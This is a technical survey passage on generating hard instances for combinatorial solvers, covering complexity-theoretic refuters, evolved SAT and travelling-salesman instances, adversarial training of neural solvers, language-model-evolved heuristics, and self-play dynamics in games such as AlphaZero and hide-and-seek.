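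A sampler with more time than the solvers can defeat many of them. Bogdanov and colleagues construct one that works against every randomised search algorithm within a chosen time limit t(n), at infinitely many sizes. It runs in time polynomial in t(n). Gutfreund and colleagues go further with a sampler that needs slightly more than polynomial time. It picks a program at random from the start of a list of all programs, runs it for a limited number of steps and outputs whatever it prints. The list contains a refuter for every polynomial-time solver. As n grows, the sampler chooses from more of the list, so the right refuter is eventually among the candidates. The chance of picking it then shrinks as more programs are added, but this decline can be made as slow as one likes. Both constructions assume that randomised polynomial-time algorithms can't solve SAT.

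If the sampler has no time limit, a single distribution can make a solver's average time match its worst-case time to within a constant factor. In 1992 Ming Li and Paul Vitányi studied the *universal distribution*, which gives an instance x a probability of about 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. For any solver that always halts, a short program can print its slowest input of length n by running the solver on all inputs of that length and comparing the times. That input therefore receives at least a fixed share of the probability given to length n, however large n is, so the solver's average time is at least a fixed fraction of its worst-case time. However, no sampler with a computable time limit can draw from this distribution.

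### Failures that no efficient generator can find

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) show in *Constructive Separations and Their Consequences* that weaker solvers can be much harder to refute than stronger ones. Suppose an algorithm must decide whether slightly more or slightly less than half the bits in a long string are ones, with a margin of ε on either side. It needs to read about 1/ε² bits, so any algorithm that reads far fewer must fail on some strings. Yet a sufficiently simple refuter that works against all such algorithms would prove that P differs from NP. By contrast, for most of the major conjectures that some class of problems is too hard for polynomial time, a proof would automatically yield efficient refuters. The SAT refuter suggests why, since it uses the solver to search for the solver's own failures. An algorithm that can only sample a few bits can't help with that search.

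Some solvers fail on instances that no efficient deterministic generator can produce. One example involves recognising strings that cannot be printed by a much shorter program within a given superpolynomial time limit. Most strings are like this, so a solver that always answers "no" is nearly always wrong. But any string that an efficient deterministic generator prints from n alone can be described briefly by the generator and n, so "no" is the right answer for it. A generator that chose strings at random would nearly always find one that the solver gets wrong.

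### Who supplies the right answers

A learner usually needs the correct answer to train on a hard instance. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) argue in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* that this requirement limits what any generator can teach. They assume that the generator runs in polynomial time, that it outputs each instance with its correct yes-or-no label, and that NP differs from coNP, the class of problems whose *no*-instances have short certificates. Most researchers believe the last assumption, which is stronger than P ≠ NP.

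The random bits that the generator used for an instance are a certificate for its label, whether yes or no, because anyone can rerun the generator with those bits and get the same instance and label. Classifying the generator's output is therefore a problem in both NP and coNP. No NP-hard problem can lie in both unless the two classes are equal, so the learner is training on an easier problem than the one intended.

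An efficient generator of labelled SAT formulas can produce any satisfiable formula by first choosing an assignment and then writing clauses that the assignment satisfies, but it must leave out some unsatisfiable formulas. *Roughly Polynomial Time* (2016) notes that generating yes-instances is often easy for natural NP-complete problems.

Yehuda and colleagues also tested networks on a database problem, deciding whether the results of one query always contain those of another. They labelled a small set of query pairs with a theorem prover and made 99 variants of each pair by rewrites that preserve the label. Five networks trained on 15 million such examples averaged 94.2% accuracy on new examples made the same way, but were much less accurate on a balanced set of 250,000 larger pairs that the prover had labelled directly. The networks had learned to exploit the way the generator made its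 examples. This danger is real, but one experiment can't show how much of the drop comes from the theorem and how much from the larger queries or this particular set of rewrites.

"Easier" in the theorem means only "not NP-hard". A generator that multiplies two large primes already has the factors of the product, so it can correctly label questions such as "does this number have a factor below k?" RSA encryption relies on such numbers being hard to factor. Yehuda and colleagues construct an artificial NP-hard problem where the first bit almost always reveals the label of any efficiently generated instance, but they don't claim the same of natural problems.

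The theorem still holds when the generator adapts to the learner, provided both run in polynomial time for polynomially many rounds. Together they then form one polynomial-time program that outputs labelled examples, so the same proof applies.

With a verifier, the generator can propose formulas without labelling them. The learner proposes an assignment, and the verifier checks it and rewards the learner if it works. Yehuda and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't cover this kind of reinforcement learning. But the verifier can't confirm that a formula is unsatisfiable, so a failed attempt may mean either that the learner missed a solution or that there was none. The dream-breaker removes this ambiguity by supplying a solution with each formula. Because all its formulas are satisfiable, a learner that only had to answer yes or no could score perfectly by always answering yes, so the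 difficulty lies in finding a satisfying assignment.

A slow exact solver can label both kinds of formula, but this breaks the polynomial-time assumption and takes more computing time. OpenAI's new SAT algorithm doesn't reduce that time in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Developers who want instances that make an exact solver slow rather than wrong don't need labels, because they only need to time the solver.

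## Evolved and learned generators of hard combinatorial problems

The SAT refuter reads the solver's code and is proven to find mistakes. Practical searches don't read the code and have no such proof. They propose instances, run the solver on them, and keep varying the ones on which it performs worst. They aren't guaranteed to find the worst case, but they work on any program that can be run, and in some versions the solver improves along with the instances.

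### Sorting networks and their parasites

Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, evolved *sorting networks* and test cases against each other. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which swaps the numbers at two given positions if they are in the wrong order. Designers want as few comparisons as possible. For 16 numbers, the best known network had 65 comparisons in 1962 and 60 in 1969, and 60 was still the record when Hillis tried to beat it.

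In the first version, only the networks evolved. The computer scored 65,536 of them on random samples of sequences, discarded the worse half, and bred the next generation by splicing together their lists of comparisons and occasionally changing a comparison. The best network it found had 65 comparisons. Populations tended to settle on a few decent designs that no small change would improve. The tests were also too easy. After the first few generations, almost every network passed most of them, so the scores did little to distinguish better networks from worse ones.

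In the second version, each network shared its place on a grid with a "parasite", a group of 10 to 20 test sequences that earned a point for each sequence the network failed to sort. Sequences that every network could sort died out. When a flawed design became common, sequences that exposed its flaw spread, and the design lost its advantage. The populations in these runs kept changing even after tens of thousands of generations, and the best network used 61 comparisons.

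That is four fewer comparisons than without parasites, but one more than the best human design. Both versions also had a head start, because Hillis built in the 32 comparisons with which most of the best known networks begin. Unlike most solvers in this section, the finished network can be checked completely. A network that sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s sorts every input, so 2^16 = 65,536 tests are enough to prove it correct. The parasites helped find the network, but its correctness doesn't depend on how well they searched.

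### What random instances leave out

Researchers often draw test instances at random, but random instances can be systematically easy. Fravel and colleagues cite an example from the algorithms researcher David Johnson. In the asymmetric travelling salesman problem, the trip from A to B may cost more than the trip back. If the costs are random whole numbers from a fixed range, large instances are easy because there is almost certainly a tour that uses only trips of the lowest possible cost.

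In a random 3-SAT formula, every clause contains three randomly chosen variables or their negations. With few clauses per variable, a formula has many satisfying assignments and a solver soon finds one. With many clauses per variable, the solver runs into contradictions after a few guesses. In between, near 4.27 clauses per variable, large formulas switch abruptly from almost always satisfiable to almost always unsatisfiable. The formulas that take solvers longest concentrate around this *phase transition*. A solver's speed at 10 clauses per variable therefore reflects that ratio more than the solver's quality.

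The average number of solutions also gives the wrong location for the transition. A given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has 2^n × (7/8)^m satisfying assignments on average. This average falls below 1 only at 5.19 clauses per variable. Between 4.27 and 5.19, almost every large formula is unsatisfiable, but a few rare formulas have so many solutions that they keep the average above 1.

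The peak in difficulty is also an average, and much harder instances exist near it. In *Evolving Binary Constraint Satisfaction Problem Instances that are Difficult to Solve*, Van Hemert (2003) looked for them with an evolutionary search. Each instance had 15 variables with 15 possible values each, and a list of pairs of values that could not occur together. The search changed this list and measured hardness by how many pairs a simple backtracking solver had to check.

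Each of the 100 runs created 6,000 instances, starting with very easy ones. Within a few generations, the runs jumped to heavily constrained instances with no solution, then drifted back toward the phase transition, although the algorithm had no information about where it was. The hardest instances they found took more checks than the hardest of a million random ones drawn from the region around the transition. These evolved instances were unsolvable, so the solver had to rule out every possibility.

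*Evolving combinatorial problem instances that are difficult to solve* (van Hemert, 2006) extended the method to satisfiability and the travelling salesman problem, and again found instances harder than those in popular benchmarks. In *Property analysis of symmetric travelling salesman problem instances acquired through evolution*, van Hemert searched for travelling salesman instances that were hard for two variants of Lin-Kernighan, a method that improves a tour by exchanging some of its edges for others. One variant corrects for clustered cities. The entries are the average numbers of exchanges on maps of 100 cities.

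| Maps | Chained Lin-Kernighan | Lin-Kernighan with cluster correction |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 130,539 | 19,660 |
| Evolved against the chained variant | 1,753,790 | 207,822 |
| Evolved against the cluster-corrected variant | 268,544 | 1,934,790 |

Evolution raised the work 13-fold for the chained variant and 98-fold for the cluster-corrected variant. Each variant needed much less work on maps evolved against the other than on maps evolved against itself, but still at least twice as much as on random maps. The maps evolved against the chained variant had more clusters than random maps, while those evolved against the cluster-corrected variant did not. The correction therefore seems to have removed one weakness but left another that random maps rarely expose.

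### A general search for slow instances

Fravel and colleagues turned this kind of search into a routine that researchers can run against their own solvers. It needs an *encoding*, which turns a list of numbers into an instance. For SAT, 3,000 numbers specify the literals in a formula with 200 variables and 1,000 three-literal clauses. A second SAT encoding adds a number that sets how many of those clauses are used. For the travelling salesman problem, 190 numbers give the distances between 20 cities. The encodings deliberately contain no expert knowledge of what makes an instance hard.

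An off-the-shelf optimiser proposes a list, the solver runs on the resulting instance, and the optimiser receives the running time and proposes another list. The full routine has three stages:

1. **Calibrate.** Choose a size at which a random instance takes 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. Tens of thousands of runs are then affordable, and timing noise doesn't swamp the measurements.
2. **Screen.** Run 20 optimisers twice each, with 15,000 evaluations per run.
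3. **Escalate.** Give the best two or three families of optimisers 100,000 evaluations per run, and run them five times.

The 20 optimisers came from a trial of up to 256, in which different kinds of optimiser performed best on different encodings. The whole project took about 184,000 processor-hours, but Fravel and colleagues estimate that the shortened routine takes a few hundred to a few thousand hours per problem.

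For SAT, the objective was the time taken by the fastest of three solvers. The pigeonhole formula states that 12 pigeons fit into 11 holes with one pigeon per hole. Two of the solvers failed to refute it within a minute, but the third, which detects symmetries, took 9 milliseconds. A search using only one of the first two solvers might have stopped at formulas like this, whereas the joint objective gives them a very low score.

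The table compares the hardest evolved instance, or *champion*, with the hardest randomly drawn instance. Besides SAT and the travelling salesman, it includes Hamiltonian cycles and flow-shop scheduling. A Hamiltonian cycle is a closed route through a network that visits every point once. In flow-shop scheduling, every job passes through the same machines in the same order, and the aim is to finish all jobs as early as possible.

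| Problem | Champion (seconds) | Hardest random draw (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, three solvers | 12.0 | 0.47 | 26 |
| Travelling salesman, 20 cities | 7.99 | 0.79 | 10 |
| Hamiltonian cycle, 20 points | 0.48 | 0.28 | 1.8 |
| Flow shop, 10 jobs and 5 machines | 238.6 | 4.50 | 53 |

The travelling-salesman and Hamiltonian-cycle figures come from random seeds that the search had not used. On the seeds it had used, the Hamiltonian-cycle ratio was 3.2. Random sampling used at least as many evaluations as one guided run, and twice as many (100,000) for the flow shop. But guided searches take more computing time per evaluation, because their instances take longer to solve as the search proceeds.

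Curated benchmarks are a harder test of blind search. Fravel and colleagues ran the three SAT solvers on 498 formulas of comparable size from past SAT competitions. The weaker of their two main champions was harder than 78% of these formulas. All the formulas that were at least as hard as it belonged to seven families that experts had designed or built special generators for. The 20-city champion took 3.6 times as long to solve as the hardest of 58 classical travelling-salesman instances, which has 229 cities, but it was much easier than instances that specialists had built to defeat the same solver.

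How well hardness carries over to other solvers varies a lot. A fourth SAT solver called march, which works on a different principle from the original three, solved the 12-second champion in 0.63 seconds. When the researchers included march in the objective (with a slightly different set of solvers), the best new champion took every solver at least 1.36 seconds, over 130 times as long as a typical random formula. In the smallest flow-shop experiment, one scheduling program took 18.2 seconds on an instance that a second program finished in 0.33 seconds. The large flow-shop champion was hard for the second program too, which found no proof of optimality within ten minutes, even though the search had never run that program.

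Even a champion instance that defeats a solver may be hard only in a narrow sense. On the 20-city instance, a simple local search came within 1% of the shortest tour's length from 262 of 300 starting tours, so a good route was easy to find. Concorde, the exact solver being targeted, also has to prove that no shorter tour exists, and that proof probably took most of its time.

### Training neural solvers on their failures

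Apart from Hillis's networks, the solvers discussed so far were fixed. A neural solver learns from examples, so its developer can add the hard instances to its training data if their correct answers are known. In *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021) avoid solving new instances by altering solved ones in ways that leave the correct answer known.

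If a formula has a known satisfying assignment, one can add or delete literals in its clauses, and the formula stays satisfiable as long as each clause keeps at least one literal that the assignment makes true. Deleting literals from an unsatisfiable formula without emptying any clause keeps it unsatisfiable, because a deletion can only make a clause harder to satisfy.

In the travelling salesman problem, one can add a city Z between two neighbours P and Q on the shortest tour. If inserting Z there adds less length than inserting it between any other pair of cities, the extended tour is the new optimum. This is because removing Z from any other tour leaves a tour at least as long as the old optimum, and putting Z back adds at least the smallest detour.

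NeuroSAT, a network that predicts whether a formula is satisfiable, is vulnerable to small changes chosen by following the gradient of its error. Changing 5% of the entries in satisfiable formulas this way reduced its accuracy on them to below 20%. Changing 0.2% reduced it to below 50%, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect. NeuroSAT's good accuracy on ordinary test formulas was therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on very similar ones.

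They then trained the network for ten more epochs, with altered formulas making up 5% of the data. Accuracy under attack rose from 50.0% to 54.0%, and on larger formulas from 39.4% to 44.4%. Ordinary accuracy also rose, by 0.5 and 1.6 percentage points respectively. Adding 10% more ordinary training data instead did not help against attacks. On SATLIB, an outside collection, accuracy fell from 66.1% to 63.7%, but results there varied so much between runs that this may be noise.

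In principle, a solver needn't sacrifice accuracy for robustness here, because every altered formula has a definite answer. But the gain was small, and strong attacks still worked. The researchers had to weaken the alterations used in training because stronger ones harmed the network, which suggests that the limit was what this network could learn.

Li, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning on the Traveling Salesman Problem*, examine a generator with a different limitation. This *hardness-adaptive curriculum*, which another group proposed in 2022, starts from uniformly random maps. It measures the hardness of a map X as

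H(X) = (tour length of the current network − tour length of a reference network) / tour length of the reference network.

It then moves every city a little in the direction that raises H, gives harder maps more weight, and trains on the result. It doesn't need an exact solver. But Li and colleagues found that the single step shifted coordinates by only about 0.08 on average, on a map one unit wide. The training maps therefore still looked uniform.

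To see what this missed, they made 10,000 test maps by drawing 50 points at a time from instances in TSPLIB, a standard collection based largely on real problems. The trained network did worst on maps with wide empty spaces between clusters, where its tours even crossed themselves, which a shortest tour on a flat map never does. To fix this, they drew the starting maps from a generative model trained on both clustered and uniform layouts, which improved robustness mainly on the worst cases. The range of instances the generator could produce mattered here as much as its ability to find hard ones.

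Some methods keep several solvers, as boosting does. *ASP* (2023) uses a game to produce a population of neural routing solvers, then combines them into one. Other methods start with SAT formulas that are already hard. Fravel and colleagues describe two, HardSATGEN and HardCore, which produce variants of these formulas and check that the variants stay hard. This gives a learner more hard training data, but neither method searches for formulas harder than the ones it started with.

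### Language models that write both programs

*ACEvo* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces both sides of the contest with programs written by a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One program generates travelling-salesman instances, and the other is a heuristic that marks the connections between cities that a local search should avoid. Quality is measured by the *optimality gap*, the percentage by which a tour's length exceeds the best known length.

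The system keeps ten heuristics and ten generators and runs for 20 rounds. In each round it tests every heuristic on every generator's instances. The model rewrites the heuristics to do better on the hardest set, then rewrites the generators to produce harder instances for the surviving heuristics. It also writes notes on why a new version did better or worse than its parent, and these go into later prompts. Selection favours strong programs but keeps some variety.

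The table gives average gaps in percent for different numbers of cities. KGLS is a hand-designed heuristic, and ReEvo uses a language model to evolve heuristics without an opposing generator.

| Instances and method | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, KGLS | 0.854 | 1.248 | 1.500 | 1.649 |
| Standard, ReEvo | 0.806 | 1.249 | 1.518 | 1.724 |
| Standard, ACEvo | 0.859 | 1.223 | 1.490 | 1.656 |
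| Generated, KGLS | 7.293 | 6.809 | 9.017 | 7.791 |
| Generated, ReEvo | 7.305 | 6.890 | 9.042 | 7.851 |
| Generated, ACEvo | 5.484 | 5.732 | 8.212 | 7.672 |

ACEvo's gains on generated instances came with almost no loss of performance on standard ones. Across the seven sizes that Duan and colleagues tested, its average gap on standard instances was 1.31%, against 1.33% for both KGLS and ReEvo. It was slightly worse than ReEvo at 400 and 500 cities and slightly better from 600 on. On the generated instances, it averaged 7.2%, against 8.2% for KGLS and 8.3% for ReEvo.

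The generated set favours ACEvo, because its own generators produced it. Even so, ACEvo's lead over KGLS shrinks from 1.8 points at 400 cities to 0.1 at 1,000. On TSPLIB, a fairer test, ACEvo had the smallest gap or tied for it on 56 of 63 instances. When the researchers switched off the adversarial feedback, the resulting heuristics' gap on hard instances rose from 8.1% to 11.4%, averaged over ten runs. So the adversarial feedback seems to have helped, beyond the model's ability to write good code.

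The final heuristic is still far from robust. Its gap on generated instances is several times its gap on standard ones, and a new search aimed at that heuristic alone might find instances where the gap is even larger. Twenty rounds are also too few to tell whether a longer contest would keep producing better heuristics or start to cycle.

### Seeds, large numbers and instances nobody would pose

A search for instances that take a solver a long time can select some that are slow partly by chance. The travelling-salesman solver Concorde makes random choices that depend on a seed. Fravel and colleagues searched for slow instances using seeds 1 to 7, then timed the slowest ones on seeds 8 to 30. The solving time for one instance fell from 9.97 seconds to 1.31. The search had selected it from many thousands of instances partly because those first seven seeds happened to make Concorde slow on it.

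As in the robot's game, randomising gives no protection once the other side can see the outcome, which fixed seeds reveal. The best 20-city champion's run time also fell on new seeds, from 13.5 to 7.99 seconds, but was still ten times that of the random control. Busy computers also produced misleading times, so the researchers took all final times on one machine under controlled conditions.

Large numbers may also create false hardness, because rounding errors can make a solver struggle with huge distances whatever the layout of the cities. The researchers therefore capped distances at 1,000 in the main experiment and 10,000 in another, and job durations at 100. The run with the higher cap produced an instance that took longer to solve, at 12.9 seconds on new seeds, but it also used a different optimiser and budget, so the cap may not be the reason. The SAT result is the best evidence that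 large numbers aren't needed, since the gain was 26-fold on formulas that contain no numbers.

The harder objection is that nobody would ever pose these instances. The SAT comparison gives this some support, because no competition formula of similar size that came from an application was nearly as hard as the champions. However, the comparison only covered formulas with up to 200 variables and 1,000 clauses, and practical formulas are often far larger. The objection is also weaker when strangers can submit formulas, since one of them may be an adversary.

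Kate Smith-Miles and colleagues developed *instance space analysis*, which helps to answer the objection by mapping where instances lie. The analyst computes features of every instance in a collection, such as the number of clusters on a map or the number of clauses per variable, and records how well each solver does. The analyst then uses the features that best predict performance to project the instances onto a plane, so that similar instances lie close together. Marking the region where each solver does well lets the analyst see where the real instances fall in relation to it.

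A champion that falls among real instances points to a weakness that users may well encounter. One that falls far from all of them may matter little in practice, or may reveal a gap in the collection. The map can also guide the generator. Fravel and colleagues note that their search can use objectives other than running time, so it could be used to find instances that fill an empty region.

The usefulness of such a map depends on its features. One of the SAT champions has 4.4 clauses per variable, close to the phase transition, and its variables are spread over the clauses much as in a random formula. Yet it takes about 12 times as long to solve as the random formula that the researchers measured at the transition. A map built from those two features would place the two formulas at almost the same point. For new problems, there may also be no real instances to put on the map. When researchers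 introduced a routing problem for fleets of electric vehicles, they had to invent its test instances as well.

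## Self-play: the opponent as a source of hard cases

A two-player game has a built-in generator of instances, because the opponent's moves determine which positions the learner has to handle. An evolutionary search for hard formulas, by contrast, needs an encoding, an optimiser and thousands of timed runs. In *self-play*, the opponent is the learner itself or one of its earlier versions, so the generator gets stronger as the learner does.

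Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain why an equal opponent is useful. They start from the Elo model, a common way of rating chess players. If agents v and w have ratings f(v) and f(w), then v beats w with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w)))),

where α sets the scale of the ratings. A small gain in v's rating raises p by α × p(1 − p) times that gain. Between equals, p(1 − p) is 0.25. If v already wins 99% of its games, it is 0.0099, so the same improvement changes the results 25 times less and the learner gets almost no signal. The signal is just as weak for a learner that loses 99% of its games. Playing against a copy keeps p near one half throughout training.

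### From Samuel's checkers to AlphaZero

Arthur Samuel of IBM used this idea in the 1950s. His checkers program played against a copy of itself and adjusted its formula for scoring positions during the game, while the copy's formula stayed fixed. If the adjusting side won, the copy was given its formula. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, trained a neural network called TD-Gammon on backgammon games against itself. After each move, the network shifted its estimate of the winning chances in the previous position toward its estimate for the new one. After about 1.5 million games, it played nearly as well as the best humans.

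DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 without any human games. Its successor AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied nearly the same loop to chess and shogi (Japanese chess):

1. **Search.** The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate v of the final result. A tree search then simulates many continuations, favouring moves with a high probability, a high estimated result and few visits so far. The visit counts give a new set of move probabilities, π.
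2. **Play.** The program chooses both sides' moves from π until the game ends with a result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
3. **Train.** The network's parameters move in the direction that reduces (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large parameters. This pulls the estimate v toward the actual result and the network's move probabilities p toward those of the search.
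4. **Repeat.** The updated network plays both sides of the next games.

Because the search looks ahead, π is usually better than the network's first guess. Training builds that improvement into the network, so the next search starts from better guesses. The result z comes from the rules of the game, which keeps training from simply reinforcing the network's own estimates.

AlphaGo Zero had a rule much like Samuel's. The best version so far generated all the games, and a new version replaced it only after winning more than 55% of the games in a match against it. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest network.

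After 700,000 training steps, AlphaZero played 100 games against the chess program Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the rest. It also won 90 of 100 games against the shogi program Elmo, losing 8, and 60 of 100 Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. The same algorithm learned all three games, but *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

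### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, used self-play to train agents at hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers earned the opposite. The hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move. The agents learned to use the objects even though they were not rewarded for touching them.

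| New strategy | Episodes since the start |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place | About 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters | About 100 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps out of the way | About 110 million |
| Seekers climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter | About 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

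Each new strategy reduced the reward that the other side earned from its previous one, which gave that side a reason to learn something new. According to OpenAI, where they worked, the researchers hadn't known that their simulator allowed some of these strategies.

The stages that appeared depended on the scale of training and on how much the environment varied. In a separate test of scale, the agents took 132.3 million episodes to learn to lock the ramps away, and agents trained with much smaller batches did not learn it in the episodes allotted. Fewer stages appeared when the rooms and objects varied less, so the opponent was not the only source of hard cases.

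The reward couldn't show how much the agents had learned, because one side's gain was the other's loss. Baker and colleagues therefore retrained the agents on five other tasks, such as counting objects, locking boxes in a set order and building a shelter. They compared them with agents trained from scratch and agents first trained to seek out unfamiliar situations. OpenAI reports that the hide-and-seek agents did better on many of the tasks, but not drastically better, and attributes the limited improvement to skills too closely tied to the original game to reuse easily. Given the hundreds of millions of episodes used in training, this is weak evidence of wider competence.

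### Winning without improving

Self-play kept producing new strategies in hide-and-seek, but it can also cycle without making an agent less exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to always playing rock is always playing paper, the best response to that is always playing scissors, and the best response to that is always playing rock again. If each version of an agent is the best response to the last, it wins every game against its predecessor, yet its exploitability stays at 1, the worst possible when a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1.

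Changing strategy gradually, as most learners do, doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an agent plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, against a copy of itself. Paper then earns 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 per game on average, scissors earns −0.1 and rock earns 0. A gradient step of size 0.1 adds a tenth of each payoff to the probability of that move, which gives 40% rock, 31% paper and 29% scissors. This is slightly further from the equilibrium of one third each.

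Each later step likewise turns the strategy about 10 degrees around the equilibrium and moves it about 1.5% farther away (a factor of √1.03). After 37 steps, the strategy has circled the equilibrium once and its exploitability has risen from 0.10 to 0.18. The average of those 37 strategies has an exploitability of only 0.013. After about three loops, the spiral reaches the edge of the strategy space and the agent stops playing scissors.

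Smaller steps slow the spiral. With a step size of 0.01, the distance grows by about 6% per loop, compared with 73% before. As the step size approaches zero, the path approaches a closed circle.

In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) prove a result for this limit that covers a family of learning rules, including gradient ascent and multiplicative weights. If a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which both sides use all their moves, then from almost every starting point the strategies return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often. The proof uses a measure of distance from the equilibrium that stays constant because the two players' learning changes it by equal and opposite amounts.

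Each player's average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and the time average of play approaches equilibrium. The strategies themselves converge only if the game has a single equilibrium in which no player randomises.

### Transitive and cyclic games

Chess differs from rock-paper-scissors in that grandmasters beat beginners. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Let φ(v, w) be the advantage of agent v over agent w, for example v's win rate minus one half. A game is *transitive* if φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w) for some rating f, so that the higher-rated agent always has the advantage. It is *cyclic* if every agent's average advantage across all opponents is zero.

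Suppose P beats Q in 90% of games, Q beats R in 90%, and R beats P in 60%. An agent's rating is its average advantage (win rate minus 0.5) over all three agents, counting zero against itself. That gives P a rating of (0.4 − 0.1)/3 = 0.1, Q a rating of 0 and R a rating of −0.1. The difference in their ratings accounts for only 0.1 of P's 0.4 advantage over Q. The other 0.3 comes from a rock-paper-scissors loop, which is strong enough that R beats P despite its lower rating.

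AlphaGo Zero's 55% rule would not catch this loop. Starting from R, the rule would replace R with Q, Q with P, and then P with R, the weakest of the three. Self-play assumes that an agent that beats its latest version also beats all the earlier ones, which holds only if the cyclic part is small. The cyclic part is also hard to measure, because some strategies may not have appeared yet. As Balduzzi and colleagues point out, someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is simply better.

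Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how much cycling there is at that skill. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where strategies lose to nearly everything, widest at intermediate skill, and narrow again near perfect play.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. The proof uses strategies that identify themselves to each other through their opening moves, then win or lose on purpose according to a prearranged table. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle. Nobody would play these strategies, though, and the proof doesn't show how much cycling occurs among players who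 are trying to win.

The rest of the claim is a hypothesis, which they tested on nine games. They typically built about 1,000 agents per game by varying how deeply a search program looked ahead, and included some that tried to lose. The cycles were widest at middling skill, as predicted. But some of the games were tiny, including Go on a 3 by 3 board, and the shape may depend on which agents they built. Games between humans provide separate support. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds the same shape, and that players have more trouble advancing at ratings where cycles are strong. In Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, *JiangJun* (2023) finds the strongest cycles at middle ratings.

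If the spinning-top hypothesis is right, it helps explain why AlphaZero needed only itself as an opponent. Tree search makes even a mediocre network play fairly well, so training starts above the skill levels where strategies most often beat each other in cycles, which form the widest part of the top. StarCraft's AlphaStar, by contrast, trained against a league of opponents.

### Pulling the strategy toward a reference

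Penalising the learner for straying from a *reference* strategy also stops the cycling. In the rock-paper-scissors example, each step multiplied the distance from equilibrium by about 1.015. If the agent moves 2% of the way toward playing each move a third of the time after each step, the combined factor is 1.015 × 0.98, or about 0.995, and the strategy spirals in toward equilibrium.

This works so well because the reference happens to be the equilibrium. In the robot's game, the equilibrium is to head straight one time in four, so a constant pull toward even odds would make the robot head straight too often. *Magnetic mirror descent*, which uses a fixed reference, has this bias unless the pull fades to zero during training. *R-NaD*, the method behind DeepMind's Stratego program DeepNash, replaces the reference with the current strategy every K steps. Once the strategy stops changing, it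 matches its reference, and both the pull and the bias disappear.

*GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) tests a third kind of reference, a running average of the learner's own past strategies. In four board games, Savcı trained a new attacker against each frozen agent. The table gives the attacker's win rate, averaged over eight runs, so a lower rate means a more robust agent.

| Game | GARIP | R-NaD | Fixed reference | Plain self-play |
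|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Othello | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Animal Shogi | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Hex | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The moving references helped greatly in Connect Four, Othello, small matrix games and a simple grid game called the Coin Game. In Animal Shogi, a miniature shogi on a 3 by 4 board, plain self-play was the hardest to exploit and beat GARIP in 59% of direct games. Savcı's explanation is that a reference helps only where plain self-play cycles. In Animal Shogi, the attacker's win rate against plain self-play fell steadily during training, from 0.52 to 0.28, whereas in Connect Four it fell only from 0.90 to 0.82.

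The explanation fits the theory, but the evidence for it is limited. Savcı worked alone, ran each setting eight to ten times, and trained the attackers for only 400 updates. In the board games, Savcı inferred the cycling from the flat curves, but a curve can also stay flat because the learner is too weak for the game, which is how Savcı explains the Hex result.

A moving reference can also become outdated and pull the learner back to a worse strategy. In the Coin Game, none of the 40 R-NaD runs became exploitable in this way when K was 100, but 55% did when K was 800. GARIP failed similarly when its average moved too slowly.

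### Positions that self-play never reaches

Even a learner that stops cycling has trained only on positions that its own play reaches. AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps on 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion in total, while Go has roughly 2 × 10^170 legal positions. Any Go program has to generalise from a tiny sample, but this sample is also biased, because it comes from games in which both sides play sensibly by the network's current standards. Positions that no sensible player would enter rarely appear, so training does little to correct the network's errors there.

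The opponent can miss those errors, even though it is trying to win, because the same network guides both sides. Suppose the network rates an odd position as lost for White, although White could win from there against this network. An outside attacker playing White would steer toward the position. In self-play, White's search relies on the same wrong estimate and avoids the position, so White never gets the unexpected win that would correct the mistake.

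AlphaZero adds random noise to its move probabilities to encourage exploration, which helps with isolated odd moves but much less with long plans. If an attack needs ten moves in a row that each have a 1% chance of being played, it will occur about once in 10^20 games. This is less of a problem in backgammon, because the dice force both players into positions that neither would have chosen.

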